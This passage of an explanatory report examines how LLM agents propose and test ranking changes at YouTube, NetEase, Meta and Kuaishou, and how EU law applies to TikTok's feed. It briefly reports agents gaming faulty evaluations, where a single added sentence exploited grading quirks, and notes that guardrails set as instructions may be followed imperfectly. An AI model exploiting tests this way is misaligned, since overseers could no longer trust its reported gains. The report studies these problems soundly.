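| Refinement of the gated path | −0.02% [−0.05, +0.01] | +0.12% [+0.05, +0.19] |
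| Rewritten reward | +0.05% [+0.02, +0.08] | +0.17% [+0.13, +0.22] |
| Tuned reward settings | +0.05% [+0.01, +0.08] | +0.21% [+0.13, +0.29] |
| **Second surface** | | |
| New optimizer (FTRL) | +0.03% [+0.01, +0.05] | +0.16% [+0.06, +0.26] |
| "Wide & Deep" network | +0.08% [+0.04, +0.13] | +1.10% [+0.98, +1.22] |

A gated path scales the output of another part of the network up or down. Six of the nine changes significantly improved the YouTube-level metric, and eight improved the surface-level one. These are the company's own results for changes that did well, so luck may have inflated some of the gains.

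Together, the two speed improvements made training eight times faster, so they did not have to raise either metric. Wang and colleagues say they did not hurt business metrics. The data show no significant loss, but the interval for the first improvement extends to −0.05%, a loss as large as the estimated gain from the rewritten reward.

The refinement of the gated path raised the metric for its own surface, but the estimated effect on YouTube as a whole was slightly negative and not significant, possibly because people watched more from this surface and less from others. Wu and colleagues saw this problem in 2024. Their model ranks videos partly by "lift", the expected future reward if the viewer clicks on a video minus the reward if the viewer ignores the whole list. Someone who ignores the recommendations on the watch page may still find something good through search or the home page. When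 the researchers set the value of ignoring the list to zero, the metric for watch-page recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the top-line metric fell by 0.46%.

The gains are modest even for a mature system. If the seven estimates for the primary surface were additive, they would total about 0.2% on the YouTube-level metric. By comparison, Wu and colleagues report a gain of 0.66% (0.60 to 0.72) in their top-line metric from a single change, a better model of how viewers move down a list of recommendations. The two papers may use different metrics, and later improvements are often harder to find.

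The 2024 system also had a way to limit the bias that arises when models in a test train on each other's data. YouTube trained the production version and each experimental version on a small slice of traffic, such as 1%, and each learned from reactions to its own rankings. This let YouTube compare a new version with the production version on similar terms. Wang and colleagues build on this system but do not say whether the agents' tests train models this way.

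### How the agents compare with engineers

Wang and colleagues compared the agents' improvements with all launches on their surface over the previous six months. On the YouTube-level metric, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of the launches that engineers had produced in the traditional way, and on the surface-level metric, 73%. The comparison covers only successful changes, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many launches it includes. Some of the engineers' launches may also have had other purposes, such as lower costs or safety, which these metrics would not measure.

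The difference in the number of experiments is much larger. Engineers ran between one and about ten a week, while the agents' workflow ran on the order of a hundred. A high volume can produce more launches even if the average idea is worse. If engineers tested five ideas a week and one in 20 was worth launching, they would launch one every four weeks. Agents that tested 100 ideas a week would launch one every week even if only one in 100 was worth launching.

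The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. At 100 experiments a week, that would be roughly $8 per experiment, not counting the computers that train and serve the candidates. Those computers cost the same for an agent's candidate as for an engineer's, so testing many more models requires much more computing. Wang and colleagues put the engineers' time at zero hours per experiment, which cannot include the work people still do at the start and end of the process.

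### What people still decide

According to Wang and colleagues, engineers only have to give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the live metrics at the end. The agents' prompts also contain important choices, since they rank the north-star metrics by importance, set the guardrails and specify how offline scoring works.

Listing metrics in order of importance doesn't settle every trade-off between them. Suppose one candidate raises the first metric by 0.05% and lowers the second by 0.10%, while another raises both by 0.03%. The order alone doesn't determine whether the extra 0.02% on the first metric justifies the loss on the second. People would argue about this in a normal launch review, but here the language model makes a preliminary judgement when it ranks candidates, and reviewers may see only the ones it kept.

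The guardrail is also weaker than the inequality in the formula suggests. It is an instruction to a language model, which may follow it imperfectly. A candidate without live results has no measured value to compare with the limit, so the agent has to guess whether the candidate will breach it. A breach would show up only after some users had received the candidate. Wang and colleagues do not describe a separate program that stops a test at the limit, though YouTube may have one.

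YouTube also has safeguards outside the reward. Human evaluators rate videos for misinformation and other problems, and a model trained on their ratings demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules. YouTube says these responsibility measures can override signals such as watch time and survey answers. If a reward favoured borderline videos, the model would therefore still demote them, as long as the agents cannot change this demotion. Wang and colleagues do not say which parts of the wider system the agents may edit.

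The researchers expect engineers to spend more of their time on guardrails, ethical constraints and long-term goals. They do not say how reviewers approve a launch or how often reviewers reject a candidate that the online agent recommends.

### When the reward comes out of a search

Christakopoulou and colleagues included satisfaction in their reward because they believed that engagement alone did not capture what people wanted. An agent can add a factor to the reward for any reason a language model generates, and the factor stays if the live metrics improve. The reward in this system is still a stated objective, but the launch process also selects it, just as it selects an optimizer or a network.

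The agents extend YouTube's existing practice of tuning its ranking through live experiments. In a passage quoted by Tubefilter (2017), a site that covers online video, YouTube's engineers described their ranking objective as "constantly being tuned based on live A/B testing results". Wu and colleagues also tuned their reward in live experiments, but the engineers chose its signals and formula themselves, so they could at least explain why each part was there. The agents' proposals come with explanations too, but the language model writes them before the test. The new factor for active engagement could therefore raise the metrics for a reason other than the one given.

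People still choose the north-star metrics, M, but the agents' search has made the reward less informative about the company's intentions. Someone checking Goodrow's statement that YouTube is designed to give people value would learn more from M and the guardrails than from the current reward, which the agents could replace within weeks. Wang and colleagues describe M both as long-term user satisfaction and as "north star business metrics", which may be the same thing or very different things.

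Searching through many rewards also makes an error in M more likely to affect which one is chosen. Suppose YouTube estimates satisfaction with a model that expects 70% of people to like quiz videos, when the true figure is 60%, and correctly expects 65% to like documentaries. A reward that moves viewing from documentaries to quizzes would raise measured satisfaction but lower actual satisfaction. Agents that try hundreds of rewards are much more likely to find such a reward than engineers who try two.

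Christakopoulou and colleagues guarded against such errors in two ways. They judged their live test with a satisfaction model separate from the one in the reward, so the recommender could not directly exploit the reward model's mistakes. They also checked the survey answers themselves, in which five-star ratings rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%.

The agents' smaller gains would be much harder to check directly with surveys. If half of all answers were five stars, the rule of thumb for sample sizes implies that detecting a relative increase of 0.05% in that share would take about 64 million answers in each group. With a 2% response rate, YouTube would have to show each group 3.2 billion surveys. It could use far fewer surveys to check the combined effect of many launches against a holdout, but for each launch it has to rely on predicted satisfaction or on behaviour.

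## NetEase and Meta: automated model search and false improvements

YouTube's agents use offline tests to screen changes and live metrics to choose among them. At NetEase, a Chinese internet company, and in Meta's search ranking, agents instead run long series of offline tests. When a test shows a large enough gain, they accept the change and look for the next one, often building on the last. Meta's agents completed more than a thousand tests in 31 days, and only the final model reached real users. Measurement errors matter more in this kind of search, because an agent that accepts a change by mistake may build on it.

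### Keep, pack or discard

NetEase's system, described in *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), works on two feeds in DASHEN, an app for gaming communities. One feed shows posts in one or two columns, and the other shows immersive videos. Several language-model agents with different specialities propose changes, and other agents look for flaws in the proposals. An ordinary program then picks a proposal, partly based on past results, and an agent writes the code. Ordinary programs also run the training, read the metrics and decide what happens to the candidate, so a language model can't approve its own change.

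The agents build on a working copy of the model called the trunk, which is separate from the baseline model that serves users. AutoLR scores each version offline with a weighted sum of metrics related to clicks and watch time:

s = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Each m is a metric, scaled so that higher is better, and engineers fix the weights w for a whole session. The candidate's gain is

Δ = s(candidate) − s(trunk)

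There are also protected metrics, which act as guardrails. For every protected metric k, the candidate must satisfy

qₖ × (mₖ(candidate) − mₖ(trunk)) ≥ −εₖ

where qₖ is +1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better, and εₖ is the loss that engineers allow. The program then applies this rule:

| Protected metrics | Gain in the score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least one outside its limit | Any | Discard |
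| All within their limits | Δ ≥ τ(keep) | Keep |
| All within their limits | τ(pack) ≤ Δ < τ(keep) | Pack |
| All within their limits | Δ < τ(pack) | Discard |

If the thresholds were 0.001 for keeping a candidate and 0.0004 for packing it (both numbers are invented), AutoLR would keep a candidate that gained 0.0012 and pack one that gained 0.0006. It would discard even a candidate that gained 0.005 if a protected metric fell too far. Only keeping a candidate changes the trunk; packing stores the candidate and its history for possible later use.

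The agents stop after packaging promising candidates with their code and results. Engineers choose which packages get an A/B test, and people still approve full rollouts in a launch review. A mistaken "keep" therefore can't reach all users without human approval. According to Zhang and colleagues, the more immediate problem is that it makes the search less reliable and wastes trials.

### Why a weight cannot replace a veto

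AutoLR's protected metrics work as a veto, and no fixed weighted sum can reproduce one. The reason is easier to see with live metrics. Imagine a guardrail that allows reports of abusive posts to rise by at most 1%. The alternative is to accept any candidate for which

gain in watch time − b × rise in reports > 0

where b is the weight on reports.

| Candidate | Gain in watch time | Rise in reports | Veto at 1% | Weighted sum with b = 0.2 | Weighted sum with b = 0.5 |
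|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | 0.4% | Passes | +0.02, passes | −0.10, fails |
| B | 0.50% | 1.2% | Fails | +0.26, passes | −0.10, fails |
| C | 1.00% | 1.2% | Fails | +0.76, passes | +0.40, passes |

With the lower weight, B and C both pass despite their breaches because their gains in watch time outweigh the penalty. Raising the weight to 0.5 stops B but not C, and it also rejects A, which is within the limit. A weight above 0.83 would stop C, but a candidate with the same rise in reports and a 2% gain could still pass unless the weight were raised again. For any finite weight b and any breach h, a gain larger than b × h passes. A penalty that applied only above 1% and exceeded every possible gain would work, but it would be equivalent to a veto.

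The weights in AutoLR's score are therefore not enough to predict all of its decisions. Zhang and colleagues have usable guardrail records for only part of one feed. These records show that some candidates scored high enough but failed because of a protected metric, but they are too incomplete to show how often this happened.

A veto can also be too strict or too loose. If engineers allow no loss, a harmless change fails about half the time on each noisy metric. With five independent protected metrics, only one harmless change in 32 would pass. If they allow a small loss, the losses can add up over many accepted changes because AutoLR compares each candidate with the current trunk, not the original model. Losses could add up the same way under Facebook's engagement test.

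The short-video company Kuaishou deliberately made its guardrails less strict. *AgentX* (2026) describes the company's system of ranking agents, which combines several business aims into one exchange score. The system blocks changes that do severe damage but refers those that do moderate damage to human reviewers, who can approve them if the benefit is large enough. AutoLR's rule forbids such exceptions. Kuaishou's designers wanted to avoid rejecting good changes because one noisy metric had dipped.

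### The KEEP ratchet

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, so every offline score contains some luck. When a candidate passes the threshold by luck, AutoLR writes it into the trunk and compares later candidates with it. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". Some or all of the recorded improvements may disappear when someone repeats the test.

In an invented example, agents try 1,000 changes that have no true effect and compare each with a fresh run of the trunk. The measured differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0005, and a change passes if its measured gain is above 0.001, or two standard deviations. About 2.3% of the changes, or 23, pass by chance, with an average apparent gain of 0.0012. Their logged gains total about 0.027, although the model is no better than before.

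The count depends on what the 0.0005 refers to. If it is the standard deviation of each run's score, the difference between two runs has a larger standard deviation, 0.0007, and about 79 changes pass.

Harmful changes can pass too. If each of the 1,000 changes worsened the score by 0.0002, and the measured differences again had a standard deviation of 0.0005, about eight would still pass. The log would show a total gain of about 0.009, but the model's true score would have worsened by 0.0016.

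Suppose the program instead stores the trunk's score and doesn't measure it again. After a lucky candidate sets a score that is 0.0012 too high, few later changes can beat it by luck. But a change with a real gain of 0.001, which would have passed half the time against an accurate score, now passes less than 1% of the time. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect "lock-in". AutoLR may be prone to it, because Zhang and colleagues write that an accepted measurement becomes the reference for later experiments. They don't say whether the trunk is ever rerun.

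AutoLR has an optional safeguard that raises the threshold when measurements are noisy:

threshold = max(τ(keep), λ × σ)

Here σ is the measured variation between repeated runs, and λ is the multiple of σ that a gain must exceed. The version that Zhang and colleagues audited had the safeguard off and no suitable measurement of σ, so the program used the fixed threshold, and one good run was enough to change the trunk.

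### What the audit could not count

The audit covers several months of logs. After removing duplicates, unfinished runs and baseline runs, Zhang and colleagues were left with 1,586 evaluations. AutoLR kept 3.82% of the candidates for the column feed and 5.03% of those for the video feed, or about 70 in all.

Nobody can tell from these logs how many of the 70 were false improvements. If none of the 1,586 changes had an effect and the threshold was always 0.001, we would expect about 36 or 125 false improvements, depending on which of the example's two noise assumptions is used. Many of the 70 would probably be real under the lower figure, but luck alone could account for all of them under the higher one. The logs contain too few repeated runs of the same version to determine which assumption is closer. They are also missing the thresholds for all of the video feed's evaluations and many of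 the column feed's.

The spread of the results suggests that the typical proposal lowered the score slightly. In each feed, the middle half of the measured gains spanned about 0.0012. If the gains were normally distributed around zero, 13–14% of them would have exceeded 0.001, but only 4.7% did so in the column feed and 8.5% in the video feed. This inference is rough because the real distribution may not be normal.

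### The winner's curse and repeated tests

The ratchet makes a well-known statistical problem last longer. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, explain that a company which picks the best performer in an experiment tends to pick one that was lucky, so the measured result overstates how well it will do later. For two candidates with true values μ₁ and μ₂ and measured values m₁ and m₂,

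E[max(m₁, m₂)] ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂)

where E means the average over many repetitions. This is the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more candidates. If two equally good models each have a measurement error of 0.0005, the apparent winner's score is on average about 0.0003 too high. With seven such models, it is about 0.0007 too high.

A company can correct for this if it knows how much candidates really differ. In the simplest version of Hu and Tang's model, with independent errors, the share of a winner's measured lead that is real is on average

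h² = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the true effects and e is the measurement error. With s at 0.0003 and e at 0.0005, h² is 26%. A candidate that measures 0.0012 better than the average of its group is probably only about 0.0003 better.

Hu and Tang tested the problem on language models that rewrite their own instructions. When the models chose rewrites using 16 questions, they scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on questions held back from the search. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) had agents perform computer tasks with different sets of written instructions, called skills, and compared pairs of skills using one attempt at each task. The better skill won 49.7% of the time, which is about chance. Both studies tested written instructions, not ranking models. AutoLR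 and Meta's agents train whole models on much more data, which reduces the noise, but the gains they are looking for are also much smaller.

Stricter acceptance rules can prevent most false improvements. *PACE* (2026) reports that agents that accepted any apparent gain made 13 to 21 changes to themselves per run, and that 72–100% of these were false according to a later audit. When changes had to pass a statistical test, the agents made fewer than one per run. In the example of 1,000 changes with no effect, requiring each change to pass the same threshold in a second, independent comparison would reduce the expected number of false improvements from 23 to about 0.5. However, a real gain of 0.001 would then pass only 25% of the time instead of 50%.

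A repeat run helps much less if the standard for passing it is low. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents that accept a small gain if a second run also beats the current champion by any amount. A change with no effect has a 50% chance of beating an accurately measured champion in each run, so at least a quarter of such changes would pass.

It is also unclear how much better the final model would be. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules over whole campaigns, and none reliably beat accepting the best-looking candidate. A strict rule keeps out harmful changes but also rejects useful ones. Zhang and colleagues propose that AutoLR hold promising candidates and change the trunk only after repeated tests under the same conditions, but they have not tested this.

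### Nine launch reviews

Live tests give separate evidence on whether AutoLR's candidates help. Zhang and colleagues report nine launch reviews, six for the column feed and three for the video feed. In eight, total time spent with content rose by between 1.01% and 1.73%, and in the ninth, the share of users who view content rose by 1.15%. Each of the agents' changes at YouTube moved its site-wide metric by less than 0.1%. DASHEN may have had more room for improvement, but the comparison is uncertain because the metrics differ and the NetEase figures are reported without confidence intervals.

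The gains in the nine reviews add up to 10.83% in time spent, 5.75% in the share of users who view content and 5.55% in valid views. Zhang and colleagues present these totals as descriptive, not as a combined effect. The totals mix two feeds, count unreported changes as zero and include only successful changes. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the design of experiments, cites Lee and Shen's finding that adding up only the significant results of many A/B tests can inflate the total. A holdout would give a better estimate of the combined effect.

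The launches also don't show how many of the 70 "keeps" were real improvements. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many candidates engineers tested on users to get nine launches. The surviving records don't reliably link an offline candidate to the package that users received, so it is impossible to check whether candidates with larger offline gains did better live.

### The click metric that Meta abandoned

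Even an accurately measured offline gain may not help users. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes how Meta's search agents had this problem in their first campaigns. The agents worked on models that rank search suggestions, not posts. The main model chooses the suggestions people see when they tap the search bar, before they type anything.

At first, the agents tried to improve a measure of how well the model separates suggestions that people click from those they ignore. They kept 10 of 64 changes to the main model, but the offline gains did not reliably carry over to live tests. Li and colleagues found that the metric gave too much weight to "direct-navigation results", which were trivial to predict. A model could score higher by predicting those clicks better, without making its suggestions more useful.

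For the next campaign, engineers looked at which offline metrics had moved together with live results in earlier experiments. They chose this objective, where lower is better:

L = 0.3 × NE(click) + 0.7 × NE(downstream)

NE is normalized entropy, the measure of prediction error that Instagram also uses, and "downstream" refers to what people do after the click. If a change improves click prediction by 0.002 but worsens downstream prediction by 0.001, L rises by 0.0001 and the change fails. The old metric measured only click prediction, so it could have favoured the change.

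Other companies have looked for offline metrics that predict live results. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports an experiment at the online retailer OTTO, where a new offline metric significantly predicted how often a click led to a purchase. But such relationships come from past changes and may not hold for the changes an agent finds by searching for a better score.

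Two of the largest gains in Meta's campaign show how this could happen. Both came from changes that reduced or removed label smoothing, a technique that trains a model to predict a small chance of an action even when the user took none. With 2% smoothing, the model predicts 11.8% for a suggestion with a true chance of 10%, and 6.9% for one with a true chance of 5%. Removing the smoothing makes both predictions more accurate and lowers normalized entropy, but doesn't change the order of the two suggestions. As with a calibration fault at Instagram, the ranking might still change if Meta combines this prediction with others. One of the two changes also altered how heavily training weighted downstream actions, so the smoothing change may not explain all of its gain.

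Agents can also find large gains that come from a fault in the test. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest improvements agents had made by rewriting instructions. A single added sentence, often one that suited a quirk of the grading, typically produced 90% of the gain. When the researchers repaired the faulty tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8. Repeating a faulty test would not have exposed the false gains, because the agents would have got the same advantage each time.

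At Kuaishou, few model designs that did well offline also did well in live tests. In a separate study of new model designs, *AgentX* reports that 104 designs beat a simplified version of the company's ranking model on public datasets. Kuaishou tested 22 of them on users. Five had positive results, and two were good enough to launch.

### Meta's 325 acceptances

In each round of the later campaign, Meta's agents usually trained seven candidates and a "variance probe", a repeat run to measure how much results varied by chance. They accepted a candidate if its weighted error was at least 0.0005 lower than the probe's. Over 131 rounds, they accepted 325 of 1,097 candidates, or 29.6%. The acceptance rate in the earlier campaign was 15.6%, but Li and colleagues caution that the objective and the search had both changed.

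They set the threshold at the average difference between historical probe runs. If that means the average absolute difference, and the noise is normal, it is possible to calculate how often a change with no effect would pass. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

average absolute difference = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

The threshold is therefore only 0.80 standard deviations above zero, and a change with no effect passes about 21% of the time. The amount of noise doesn't affect this rate, because the threshold scales with the noise. If none of the 1,097 candidates had made any difference, about 233 would have passed. The number of false improvements was probably lower, since many candidates must have made the model clearly worse and had little chance of passing.

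Sharing one probe also makes mistakes come in groups. If the probe scores one standard deviation worse than usual, each change with no effect has a 45% chance of passing. If it scores one standard deviation better than usual, the chance is less than 2%.

If all 325 accepted changes had been real gains that added up, the objective would have improved by at least 0.16. It improved by 0.0224, from 0.6611 to 0.6388. Some changes may have passed their tests by luck, but there are other possible reasons for the difference. Agents tested changes in parallel and may not have carried every accepted one forward, and two changes can fix the same weakness. But Li and colleagues say that some of the changes in the final model made the objective worse. In one case, the agents reverted a change after 18 further experiments showed that it did harm.

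Li and colleagues therefore say that the acceptances should be "interpreted as search decisions". An acceptance determines what the agents try or build on next. It doesn't establish that the change works, though someone could mistake the acceptance rate for a success rate. A loose threshold can be reasonable for guiding the search, because a strict one would discard many small gains that might be useful in combination.

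All the candidates were also evaluated on the same fixed data, with about 131,000 examples for clicks and 55,000 for downstream actions. After a thousand attempts, some accepted changes may fit quirks of those examples. The probe can't detect this because it measures variation between training runs, not whether a gain would appear on other data.

### The live result and the slower page

Engineers reviewed the final model and compared it with the existing one in an A/B test lasting about a week. Searches rose by 0.23% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%), which is good evidence that the final model increased searching. The result for downstream engagement was weaker, even though that metric made up 70% of the offline objective. Li and colleagues call it "directionally positive" but give no figure.

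The test measures all the changes together, so it can't show which of them helped. If 20 changes had contributed equally, each would have raised searches by about 0.01%. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting an effect that small would take 400 times as many users as detecting the total effect.

The new model also made the suggestions slower to appear, which worsened a guardrail metric. Li and colleagues do not say by how much, but they describe the delay as an accepted trade-off for more engagement. The agents' objective contained only prediction errors, so it did not reward faster models. People weighed the delay against the gain and chose to launch. A strict veto on display time could have stopped the launch despite the extra searches.

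### How far human approval extends

Companies differ in how much agents may do before a person has to agree. Meta's separate system for advertising models, described in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), has the most frequent human checks of the four systems in the table.

| System | During the search | Before a live test | Before full rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
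| AutoLR | Engineers set the metrics, the limits and the code that agents may edit | Engineers choose the candidates | Launch review |
| Meta's search agents | Engineers set the objective and can redirect the agents | Engineers review the final model | Engineers decide |
| AgentX | People approve ideas before agents write code | Agents set up the test within fixed limits | Agents give a verdict, and people review risky cases |
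| Meta's advertising agents | An engineer can approve, change or stop the work after every stage | Proposals go through standard review | Not described |

In three weeks, *AgentX* turned 10 of 374 ideas into changes fit for launch. Only 106 ideas passed the checks before coding, which included human review. In almost two-thirds of the rejections, another experiment or a holdout was already using the setting that the agents wanted to change. Only about 1% were for weak reasoning or a risk to guardrails, so a rejected idea wasn't necessarily judged bad for users. Agents then coded 100 of the approved ideas and launched them in live tests, which were the main way of judging their effects.

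Gao and colleagues report only offline results so far for Meta's advertising agents. Some gains vanished when the baseline model changed during the work. The agents also sometimes promoted a candidate after a single lucky run, despite the frequent checkpoints. Automatically repeating runs with noisy results substantially reduced this problem. A reviewer who sees one good score can't tell whether it was luck, so human approval does little to prevent false improvements unless the reviewer also sees the repeated measurements.

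## TikTok and the European Union: a legal duty to assess risk before launch

In the cases described so far, the people who approve a ranking change work for the company that built it. In the European Union (EU), a law also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before certain launches. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. In November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's personalised For You feed breaks the law.

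### What the law requires

The European Parliament and Council adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, in 2022. Its strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Several DSA articles affect ranking.

| Article | What a very large platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 and 38 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender systems and their relative importance, and offer at least one version that does not use profiling |
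| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including risks to minors, mental well-being and elections |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include testing and adapting recommender systems |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 42 | Publish the risk assessment and the audit report, after removing confidential information |

Under Article 34, a platform must assess risks at least once a year and before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The Act defines neither "functionalities" nor "critical". The platform does the assessment itself and does not need the Commission's approval to launch.

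Platforms must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request, as PPC Land's *systemic risk* explains. The Act's introductory text lists data on algorithm testing among these documents, and Article 40 lets the Commission demand an explanation of how a platform tests its recommender systems. The Commission can therefore see unpublished evidence from a platform's experiments.

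The public gets much less information, since a platform might satisfy Article 27 by stating that viewing time matters most and explaining why, without publishing its weights or the metrics that decide a launch. X's code releases contain far more detail than such a summary. Key terms such as "most significant" criteria are undefined, so platforms and auditors have developed their own interpretations, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026).

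### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. The app's rewards programme gave people points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, according to the Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. People could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers.

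The Commission asked TikTok for information on 17 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and opened formal proceedings on 22 April. The Commission was concerned that the TikTok Lite rewards programme could be addictive. TikTok had not carried out a risk assessment or sent the Commission a report before launching it, according to *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*, an article in IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. TikTok suspended the programme soon after the proceedings began.

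TikTok then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission made both commitments legally binding on 5 August. Breaching either would automatically breach the DSA and could lead to a fine (EU Reporter, 2024). This was the first case the Commission closed under the DSA, 105 days after opening it. TikTok told Fortune (2024) that it was pleased with the outcome.

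The disputed feature was a rewards programme, not a ranking model, and neither commitment restricts how TikTok ranks videos. The programme could still have affected ranking indirectly, because ranking models learn from likes and viewing. If people like videos to earn points, their likes become a less accurate record of what they enjoy.

The case shows that the Commission can act quickly against a launch, but that it acts after the launch has happened. The app was already in use in two countries when the Commission asked about it. The missing risk assessment made the case easier, because the Commission could object to its absence without first proving that the programme had harmed anyone. The launch was also visible, whereas a new ranking model used for 1% of users looks like the old one, and outsiders would probably not know that it existed. Because the case ended with commitments, the Commission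 never had to issue a final decision on what makes an impact "critical".

### From app features to the ranking itself

The Commission opened a broader investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and another that December, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. The digital rights group EFF quotes the Commission as saying it would examine TikTok's recommender systems, notably the risk that people could manipulate them with coordinated fake activity.

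| Subject | Step taken | Connection with ranking |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Indirect at most |
| Romanian election | Proceedings opened, December 2024 | Manipulation of the recommender |
| Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding, October 2025 | Affects what outsiders can study |
| Advertising transparency | Binding commitments, December 2025 | None directly |
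| Addictive design | Preliminary finding, February 2026 | The recommender is one of several features |
| Protection of minors | Preliminary finding, July 2026 | Mainly concerns other risks |
| Rabbit holes in the For You feed | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | The recommender is the main subject |

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender system". It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

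The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, according to a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May. Other platforms treat frequent visits as a success, and Facebook weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts to avoid losing visits. If a candidate model raised sessions by 0.2%, a launch reviewer might count this as a gain and a regulator as a warning, and neither could tell from the figure alone who was right.

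The November findings, which the Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, concern "rabbit holes". The more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission thinks this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, even if each one is acceptable on its own. It found fault with both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it.

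A senior EU official said that the February findings had focused on features such as notifications, while the new ones concerned the algorithm itself. The official also acknowledged that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on people's explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to use and regularly test its algorithm.

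According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented its platform, and that users had direct control over what they saw. The findings are preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and respond in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

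### What removing viewing time would change

One of the Commission's objections is that tapping "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of the person's stated wish, according to *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, a report by the Czech news channel ČT24. An invented scoring formula shows how this could happen. In this example, the viewer has already tapped "not interested" on a video about loneliness, and the model predicts that another tap is fairly likely.

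| | Another video about loneliness | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Points for viewing, at 0.01 per second | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Predicted chance of "not interested" | 5% | 1% |
| Points for "not interested", with a weight of −4 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Total without viewing time | −0.20 | −0.04 |

The video about loneliness ranks first because the viewer is likely to keep watching it. Without the points for viewing time, the cooking video ranks first.

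TikTok could remove viewing time from its scoring formula and still use it to decide which models to launch, since time spent is one of the company's key metrics. If reviewers kept choosing models that raised time spent in other ways, such as by relying more on likes for videos about a person's recent interests, the feed could again favour videos that hold people's attention. To prevent this, the Commission would have to examine launch decisions as well as the formula.

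Testing the algorithm regularly, as suggested, would do little about rabbit holes unless the tests measured how often people see similar videos. Large platforms already test their rankings constantly for effects on engagement.

### What TikTok's risk report measures

In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok calls this problem "Concentrated Content". Its main safeguard is a set of "dispersion models", which are meant to avoid series of similar videos on themes that could be harmful in large amounts.

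Isola finds that the report gives no limit for how much repetition TikTok tolerates and states only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". The limit matters because a feed can look varied at any moment and still include many similar videos in total. If a rule allowed at most one video about sadness in any five consecutive videos, someone who watched 200 videos could still see 40 about sadness. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's efforts to recommend more varied videos do not significantly reduce the number of similar ones.

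TikTok gives one set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and social comparison. It rates the severity as medium-high, the probability as likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. Isola points out that part of the evidence for this last rating is the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove, so removals can't show whether it works. For tools that users control, the report gives the number of people who adopt them but doesn't measure the tools' effects.

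An A/B test would provide much better evidence. TikTok could switch dispersion off for a small random group and compare how many videos on the same sensitive theme each person sees in a week. Ethical concerns might rule this out for minors, in which case TikTok could compare a weak version with a strong one. It could also make repeated exposure a guardrail metric for launches, which would affect the choice of model for everyone instead of only rearranging the videos in one person's feed, as dispersion does.

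Platforms may leave relevant measurements out of their reports. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), compares EU risk assessments with documents from lawsuits in the US. Internal studies suggest that Meta and TikTok each classed millions of American minors as showing "objectively harmful usage" or "problematic use", but such data is largely absent from the EU reports. KGI calls for platforms to disclose the internal metrics and tests they use to evaluate risk. Lawyers in the US choose documents to support a case, so the documents may give a one-sided picture, but they show that the companies could measure more than they published.

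The reports don't seem to be improving quickly in how they treat risks to elections and public debate either. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on these risks in the reports published in November 2025.

### What auditors check

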